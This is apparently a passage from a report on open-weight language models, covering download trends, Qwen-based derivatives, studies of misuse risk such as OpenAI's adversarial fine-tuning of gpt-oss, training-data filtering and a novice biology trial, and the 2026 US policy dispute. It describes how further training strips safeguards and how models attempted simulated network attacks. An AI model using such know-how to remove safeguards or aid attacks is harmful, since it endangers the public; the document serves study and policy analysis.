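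Subject to that limitation, their figures suggest that independent developers matter a good deal. Models from unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face's spring review, which draws on the same research. Industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%.

Much of that rise came from repackaging. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6% and Qwen at 4.6%. This account converts other developers' models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on a personal computer. A download of its copy of a Qwen model counts toward lmstudio-community, although Alibaba trained the model.

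When Longpre and colleagues instead credited each derivative to the developer of its base model, the share held by developers outside the top 20 still grew from 20% to more than 50%. Repackaging therefore cannot explain the whole shift away from the largest companies. But the figure is weak evidence about student language models, because it covers every type of model, including image generators, and the developers outside the top 20 include many companies.

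Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded language models in each of seven size classes, as of May 2026. Three of these 70 models clearly came from small teams: EleutherAI's 160-million-weight Pythia model and two models that Mistral released in December 2023. Mistral published five more of the 70 as it grew. The lists include no student projects, but they do include Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from which the Stanford and Berkeley groups made s1 and Sky-T1. It had 22.2 million downloads.

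Organisations that publish everything about their models have found a modest audience. The Allen Institute for AI, which is larger than a small team, had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. In February 2026, Qwen models had that many downloads in less than three days.

A large, freely licensed model does not always find users. In an early count, Interconnects found 410,100 downloads for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and 1,200 for K2-Horizon, a university-led model released the same day under a more permissive licence. The gap in ability between the two models probably explains part of the difference, and Z.AI also had an established following.

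Some small developers now publish models without training anything. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, describe how seven researchers at VIDRAFT, a company in Seoul, merged existing models. They took two models that other training had produced from the same base, and mixed the changes:

new weights = base + (1 − r) × change in model A + r × change in model B

If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B, and r is 0.25, the merged weight is 0.55. The researchers set r separately for each block of weights. They measured which blocks responded most to reasoning problems, then had a program try many combinations and keep the ones that scored best.

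Their main model answered 86.9% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly, and they ranked it sixth of 1,252 models. Its two parent models had scored 85.5% and 86.2%, so on this 198-question test it beat the better parent by between one and two questions. The method is cheap and may be useful, but nearly all of the ability behind that ranking came from the people who trained the parents, so downloads of such a model are weak evidence of what a small company can build.

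### What small teams build on

Since 2024, most people who modify language models have moved to Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The count relies on uploaders to label which model they started from, and spam distorted the figures for at least one month, but the trend is too large for either problem to explain.

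Chinese developers together had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, so Qwen accounted for almost all of that share. DeepSeek, which is just as famous, had very little. It leads in downloads of models above 250 billion weights, which few people can fine-tune. Alibaba publishes Qwen models in many sizes, including some that a student can fine-tune on one GPU. The AI Wire, citing the summer report, also attributes Qwen's lead to regular releases and permissive licences.

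Constellation Research quotes that report's total of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, compared with 82,506 for Google's. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, without pausing between Alibaba's launches. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000.

华尔街见闻 reports that most open models above 100 billion weights released by American organisations in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tunes, quantizations, conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. The chip maker AMD uploaded many versions of very large models converted to suit its own hardware, and each one counts as an American release. The count therefore doesn't show that most American developers had given up training their own models.

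The summer report's main examples of original American models of that size came from only three developers: Nvidia, the well-funded start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and Arcee, a company of about 30 people that made Trinity Large. A small team can therefore still matter at this scale, partly because so few American organisations publish such models.

When so many developers rely on one supplier, any gap or slant in Qwen's training text may carry over to tens of thousands of derivatives. The Open Source Initiative argues that when a developer withholds its data and code, its choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

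### Why people choose open models

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) looked for motives, which download counts don't show, on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, days after the LLaMA leak, to January 2025. They used a program to sort the posts into topics, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

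The forum's members wanted privacy and enjoyed experimenting. They also valued reliability, since a company cannot change or withdraw a model stored on a user's own disk. Another motive was to avoid what they saw as censorship by commercial chatbots. Both a novelist whose chatbot will not write a murder scene and someone with worse intentions could have that motive, and the study does not measure how common either is.

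People were discouraged from using open models because the software for running them is scattered across many projects and takes time to learn. Closed models also performed better, particularly in languages other than English, and used resources more efficiently.

Members disagreed about what "open" means. Some accepted only models that others could rebuild from published data and code, or that met the traditional rules for software licences. Lee and colleagues call the rest pragmatists, because they welcomed any release that let them do something useful, even if it included only the weights. This helps explain how Qwen became so popular without publishing its training data.

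The complaints about software also suggest why small teams rarely succeed with a new design. Lee and colleagues recommend that developers make their models work with the community's tools from the first day. This takes little extra work for a student group that fine-tunes Qwen, because the tools already support Qwen, but a group that invents its own architecture must write new code for it or persuade volunteers to do so.

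The study describes one group of enthusiasts, and a single researcher coded their posts into themes. It ends just as DeepSeek's R1 was changing what open models could do. Businesses and universities may choose differently. Researchers do use open models heavily. According to Hugging Face's autumn report, three times as many papers at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

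### How typical the fast successes are

Models such as Vicuna and Mistral 7B are rare exceptions among the millions on Hugging Face, where six in seven never reach 200 downloads. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because many repositories hold tests, near-copies and abandoned coursework that nobody meant to publicise. A serious release from a university group presumably does much better than average. Measuring how much better would require listing every such release from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and tracking their downloads, which no published study has done.

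Hugging Face's spring review ranks individual users fourth among the creators of new trending models in 2025, but the models that gained likes fastest came from companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise the site has recorded. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini had the fastest rise for a Western model, with 6,921 likes in 13 days.

Interest in a model usually fades quickly, whoever made it. According to the spring review, it peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A large company can renew interest by releasing another model, but students often don't have one ready. By the time interest fades, someone has usually got better results by fine-tuning a newer base model. Pythia is an exception, and researchers still use it.

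When people say that a few students can build a model that spreads within weeks, they are usually describing an unusual derivative, and they often measure its spread by likes or news coverage. The claim is more accurate for base models from large companies, which reach millions of downloads in weeks.

Low download counts are weak evidence that a model won't be misused, though, because a fraudster needs only one copy. A regulator who used downloads to decide which models to examine first would examine the harmless all-MiniLM-L6-v2 long before a derivative with no safeguards and 150 downloads.

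## 2025 and 2026: Tests of the risk an open release adds

The biology experiments of 2023 and 2024 used models far weaker than today's, and none directly compared open models with closed ones. Since August 2025, researchers have tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make an open-weight model, and whether a developer can limit the danger by controlling what the model learns. Further training can remove safeguards that a developer adds after a model's main training, so testing only the released version can badly understate the risk.

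The price of these tests matters as well, since a small team may be unable to pay for them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach what the company calls High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

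In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, then measured those capabilities. They assumed an attacker who was an expert with a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests.

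For biology, they compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had rated o3 below High.

Four in-house tests covered practical knowledge that papers tend to leave out, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and open-ended questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. For the newest test, biologists with doctorates wrote up procedures they had used but that could not be found online, and the model had to work out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests.

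The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one in-house test and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but it clearly led all the others only on the new test of failed experiments. On SecureBio's tests, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points.

The researchers tested cybersecurity skills with puzzles from hacking contests and five simulated computer networks, using o3 as the only comparison. The extra training made little difference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Many failures came from mistakes that had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging the time available or giving up on a promising approach.

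Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. Their comparison with other open models probably overstates the addition, because they gave extra training only to gpt-oss.

The study is less reassuring about absolute risk. By then OpenAI was treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 was a fairly low standard for comparison. The researchers warn that a series of open releases could together raise risk to a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. Their results also describe the open models of mid-2025, which current ones have long overtaken.

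### Deep Ignorance: training without the hazardous text

Refusals fail because the model still has the knowledge they are meant to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from acquiring that knowledge at all. Most of the ten researchers worked at EleutherAI, the former volunteer group, or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

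The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, using the same design as one of EleutherAI's Pythia models. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, and varied how they filtered this text between models.

The filter first searched each document for 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. Almost 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained fewer than two of these terms, and the filter kept them. The strict version discarded the rest. A milder version, which the researchers applied to the last 50 billion tokens, passed documents with two or more of the terms to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples.

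Used alone, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in one test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes ordinary medical terms such as "inactivated vaccine".

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that relate to biological weapons. Guessing should score 25%, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the 405 questions, out of 1,273, that three other models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

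| Training text | Biothreat facts, multiple choice | Biothreat facts, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter in the last phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. They still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some questions contained clues the researchers had missed. The milder filter barely reduced general knowledge.

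The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the other safeguards tested. A student group could therefore adapt a filtered model for an innocent purpose without accidentally making it dangerous.

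Training for 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Each test run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can train for a hundred steps can probably train for thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

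#### What the filtering cost

A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs. Training a single model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or $31,000 at $2 an hour, and the rest of the money went to comparing filters. CoreWeave, which had lent EleutherAI the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, also donated computing for developing the filters.

The researchers calculate that filtering added less than 1% to the arithmetic operations used in training. It took a larger share of machine time, occupying 80 H100s for a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the time needed to train one model. The word search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for part of this. Even so, a team that can afford to train a base model of this size has the money to filter its text.

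A team that adapts another developer's model cannot use the filtering method, because the base model has already learned from its training text. The Alpaca, Vicuna and s1 teams would have had to rely on Meta or Alibaba to do the filtering.

#### Where the filtering fails

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but a user can supply them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a Claude model to help write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. When given the relevant summary with each question, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Another safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with supplied text.

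They point out that if a search tool can find a dangerous passage, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. That is a good answer when one paragraph contains everything the person needs. It is less convincing for an agent that can search for hundreds of papers, compare them and work out a plan, since most novices could not do that themselves.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other researchers have filtered toxic text out of training data, but this did not reliably make their models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering removes precise facts found in relatively few documents, while a model can learn a general tendency, such as rudeness, from almost any text. Filtering GPT-J's training text would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan, and no filter could remove what a model needs to write a fraudulent letter.

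OpenAI had less success with a weaker version of the idea, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without this reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, think the details of the filter matter. They add that developers seldom publish how much text they removed, which makes it hard to compare results between developers.

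It is also uncertain whether the result would hold for a leading model. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained to hold a conversation. According to Casper and colleagues, it is unresolved whether a larger model needs heavier filtering, and whether it could work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless text that a filter leaves in.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

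In October 2026 Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking, in a model with about 3 trillion weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November.

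Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Even with the cuts, the score rose by about 48 points in three months, instead of about 57, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

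DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. By this measure Moonshot achieved its aim, because the version it released scored no higher than models people could already download, and the other version would have. But if every developer stays just below the best open model, one careless release raises the limit for all of them.

The small effect is not surprising, because much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing it. Casper and colleagues give cybersecurity as a case where nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive abilities. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. The 81% figure applies to the model as released, so unlike the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, it does not show how well the cuts would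 survive further training.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Unlike the tests described so far, which scored models, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people did laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in four-hour laboratory sessions. Together, the tasks represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

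The researchers randomly gave 76 participants the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The main question was how many participants would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with the models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

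Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave poor help with assembling the DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials.

The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

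Nobody in the trial used an open-weight model, so it cannot show what publishing weights adds. The closed models resembled open ones in that their filters were off, but participants could not retrain them as an attacker can retrain downloaded weights. The trial is even weaker evidence about later models, which are much stronger, or about people who are better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so completing all five would not have meant that someone could carry out a whole project.

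### How many months open models trail closed ones

Testing today's closed models still helps in judging open ones, because it gives some idea of what people will be able to download later. The estimated delay depends on what researchers compare.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed ones had already achieved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two more estimates of the lag, one from Epoch AI's index of general ability and one of Mozilla's own, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch index that covers only cybersecurity.

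| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, quoted by Mozilla | General ability, September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Mozilla's figure comes from a simple calculation. The best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, judged by how long the tasks take a person. The length that closed models can manage has been doubling every 5.5 months, so

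lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, but the gap has probably narrowed since then.

In cybersecurity the difference was still large when the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes a second test, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

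These scores overstate the advantage of closed models for an ordinary criminal. The American models ran without the outer safeguards that their makers apply to the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone who cannot get past a closed model's filters may therefore find a weaker open model more useful.

#### Why the gap limits preparation

In 2024 the NTIA advised the US government to watch closed models for dangerous abilities and prepare before open models caught up. If open models trail closed ones by four months, defenders have only about that long after a closed model's release to prepare. Governments could gain some time by testing closed models before release, but they will have no time to prepare if they wait until an open model proves dangerous.

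Four months is short for this kind of work. The last session of the novice trial was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results nearly six months later, in February 2026. By most of the estimates above, open models could have caught up with the tested ones before the results were published. Finding and repairing flaws in old software, or changing a law, can easily take longer.

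Test scores can also change quickly. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Within months, closed models began to succeed and open ones followed, so the zeros were not a reliable sign that defenders had several safe years.

Small teams rarely shorten the gap, because their own base models are usually well behind the best open ones. Their derivatives appear much faster. Two days after R1 came out, Bespoke Labs published a model trained on its answers. Once a large company releases a capable base model, defenders should expect altered versions within days.

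### Which tests a small team could run

Small teams could not repeat most of these studies before releasing a model. The gpt-oss study relied on OpenAI's own training tools, private biology datasets and a large computing budget. In the novice trial, participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 hours of paid time in a specialised laboratory. EleutherAI's filtering work is the exception, but it still required nearly half a million dollars of computing and a government partner.

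A student group can run public tests such as WMDP-Bio in an afternoon. If it runs them on both the base model and its own derivative, it can see whether fine-tuning has increased the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. For a model like s1, trained on 1,000 mostly mathematical problems, the scores should barely change. The comparison would catch an accidental increase, but it would not show what an attacker could turn the model into. A quick test can also produce a misleading score, as the longest-answer trick shows.

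The students would learn more from thorough tests of the base model, but only a large developer or a public body can afford to run them. Whether such tests exist depends on which developer's model the students chose.

### Uneven practice and unsolved problems

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reviewed how companies decide what to release. In July 2025 they found no common standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. Some companies had detailed safety procedures and others had almost none. Mistral had published a system for moderating what users type but no tests of dangerous abilities. Meta had a safety framework but released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against it.

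One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing. Özcan and colleagues propose requiring more evidence for the release of more capable models. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, published days later, and Moonshot's data removal show that some open developers have since done more, but both companies decided for themselves what to test and what result would be good enough.

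A student group that builds on an untested model inherits any flaws it has. The group could choose a better-tested model, but students usually choose by performance, size and licence, and the developer of the best small model may publish little about safety.

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models. For teams that make derivatives, the worst is the lack of a lasting safeguard they can add themselves. These teams start from a model that is already trained, so they cannot filter its original training data, and safeguards added after training fail most easily.

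Releasing a model in stages could reveal problems while the team can still correct them, but the team then has to run the model on its own servers and monitor its use. The Alpaca group took down its public demo partly because of hosting costs. Tracking a model after release is harder still, because copies and derivatives spread across many sites.

Casper and colleagues point out a different problem for teams that train from scratch, which may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. A large company can afford to retrain, but EleutherAI's volunteers could train GPT-NeoX-20B only once.

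## July to December 2026: The dispute over restricting open weights

Small teams that fine-tune a public model rely on its original developer to have tested it thoroughly, and in mid-2026 the US government had no detailed standards for such tests. That July, a Chinese open-weight model came close to the best American ones, and officials in Washington began to talk about restricting such models. The companies that responded disagreed about how far the government should go. They said little about students, but some of their proposals would affect anyone who builds on a public model.

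### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 17 July 2026. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that, in the company's own tests, the model generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but fell short of the newer Claude Fable 5. Demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after three days. It still promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and did so.

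Giving K3 away made commercial sense for Moonshot, which was short of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that other companies could host K3 on their own machines, so it would reach more people than Moonshot could serve. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and API access. Chan added that American export controls, which have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022, make this strategy more attractive. The controls may therefore have encouraged the releases that American officials now wanted to restrict.

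The Trump administration had favoured open models. In its policy plan of July 2025, it called on developers to make them freely available, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). In the same plan, it told the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Promoting open models while discouraging Chinese ones became harder once most of the best open models were Chinese.

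Officials were considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models, according to press reports of 20 July summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The officials were reacting to Moonshot, which investors valued at $35 billion, and to K3, which is too large for most students to run.

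### The industry letter of 24 July

On 24 July a group of technology companies and investors published an open letter against restricting open weights. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and two companies that trained base models while they were small, Mistral and Arcee. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 companies that day. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

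The signatories begin with the history of open-source software. Its pioneers in the 1980s rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight company control, and their successors' code now runs most of the internet. The signatories want open weights to become a similar shared foundation that businesses and universities can build on without training a model from scratch.

They also argue that open weights increase competition among model developers, and among companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, because many organisations can adapt and host the same model. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier.

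On safety, the letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. But the signatories think defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they could not find in a closed one. They warn that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure". They ask the government to pay for computing, datasets and evaluation tools that start-ups and researchers can share, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

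The comparison with open-source software is only partly sound. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of source code, but nobody can find a fault by reading trillions of weights, and most of these developers keep their training data private. The argument that open weights help competition is stronger, since K3 gave other companies a model close to the best closed ones.

The signatories do not say how capable a model would have to be before publishing it became too dangerous. EleutherAI, which joined the letter, had accepted years earlier that some models would be too dangerous to publish, when it said it would not release one with a quadrillion weights.

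### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, the day K3's weights came out, saying the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. A ban on open weights would not prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret and gave only to the army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely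 to be the attackers.

He therefore asks for three other measures:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Act against "industrial-scale" distillation.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei rejects the signatories' assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants to settle such questions case by case through testing. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules, an approach that might make open models safer.

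Amodei's own proposal is open to the objection he raises against a ban. An American testing law would not bind Moonshot, just as a ban on business use would not stop a criminal. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Without an agreement, American developers would have to test their models, while stronger Chinese models could be released untested.

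The statement does not define "sufficiently capable" or explain what should happen when a model fails testing. A company can add filters to a closed model that fails and still offer it. If an open model fails and its developer cannot find a lasting fix, the only effective remedy is to keep the weights private. For those models, mandatory testing with consequences for failure would amount to a conditional ban on release.

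### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an AI adviser to the Trump administration, suspected that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. He and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep competitors out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give up leadership in open models to other countries.

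Amodei admits that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. Outsiders cannot check his motives, and many signatories of the letter also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for running them.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading closed-model companies, differ on testing, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes them as allies. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports on the results and penalties for companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. OpenAI also signed the July letter, though it wants a national framework to cover open models and has not described that framework in detail.

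One can judge the risk of entrenchment without knowing anyone's motives by comparing the cost of testing with the cost of training. Suppose a full set of tests costs $500,000. That would be 0.1% of a $500 million training budget, 2.5% of the $20 million that Arcee spent on its Trinity models, and more than 800 times the $600 that the Stanford students spent on Alpaca.

Requiring every model to be tested would therefore stop almost all student releases. An exemption for weaker models would solve that problem, but start-ups whose models are just capable enough to need testing would then be at the greatest disadvantage, because they compete with companies that can easily afford the tests.

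### The distillation dispute

Amodei worries that Chinese companies can use distillation to make up for some of the chips they cannot buy. He says distillation can bring them within a few months of the leading American companies but cannot put them ahead. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency views Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual-property theft.

The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal way to improve and evaluate models. They distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they would address through targeted legal and commercial measures. Anthropic also wants targeted action, so the two sides mostly disagree about how serious the problem is, and neither explains where legitimate distillation ends.

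That definition matters a lot to small teams. The Alpaca and s1 groups both trained their models on answers from closed models. A law against the technique itself would cover both projects, even though neither resembles an industrial operation.

A limit based only on volume could also restrict a small company such as Arcee, which may train on trillions of tokens of synthetic text. A fairer rule would consider how a developer got the text, for example whether it used thousands of false accounts to evade a provider's limits.

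Enforcement would be difficult under any definition. Weights don't record where the training text came from, and a model can learn another model's phrases from web pages that quote them. Open-model advocates told Axios that treating distillation as theft could therefore restrict models that developers had built independently. A small team that publishes its data could defend itself more easily, but it would also give accusers more evidence of any distillation it had done.

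### The White House testing framework

On 2 June, before K3 appeared, President Trump had ordered officials to create a voluntary system for testing advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials presented the framework to major technology companies and "a variety of smaller companies" on 4 August.

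Under the framework, a developer may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered a model only if it was closed, had state-of-the-art abilities and presented a national-security risk. Officials had not clearly defined either of the last two conditions. The framework exempted open models and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. Sources also expected it to exempt many companies with less advanced systems. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three other people who knew the policy and confirmed the exemption for open models.

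Under the exemption, the government would examine American companies' closed models but not the Chinese open models that worried it most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. It depends on companies wanting the administration's goodwill, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek it.

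Some developers of open models disliked being left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they feared customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model. A bank might well choose a reviewed closed model over an unreviewed open one, even if nobody had found a fault in the open model.

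Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to add open models that reached frontier-level abilities. But the administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether it had added them.

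People who otherwise disagree criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that only the companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had also criticised the senators' 2023 letter on LLaMA, complained of a "de facto licensing regime".

Secrecy is also a practical problem for small teams. The June order allowed officials to classify the tests that determine which models are covered, and gave the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A university group cannot run a classified test on its own model, while a large company can ask its contacts in Washington whether its models are covered.

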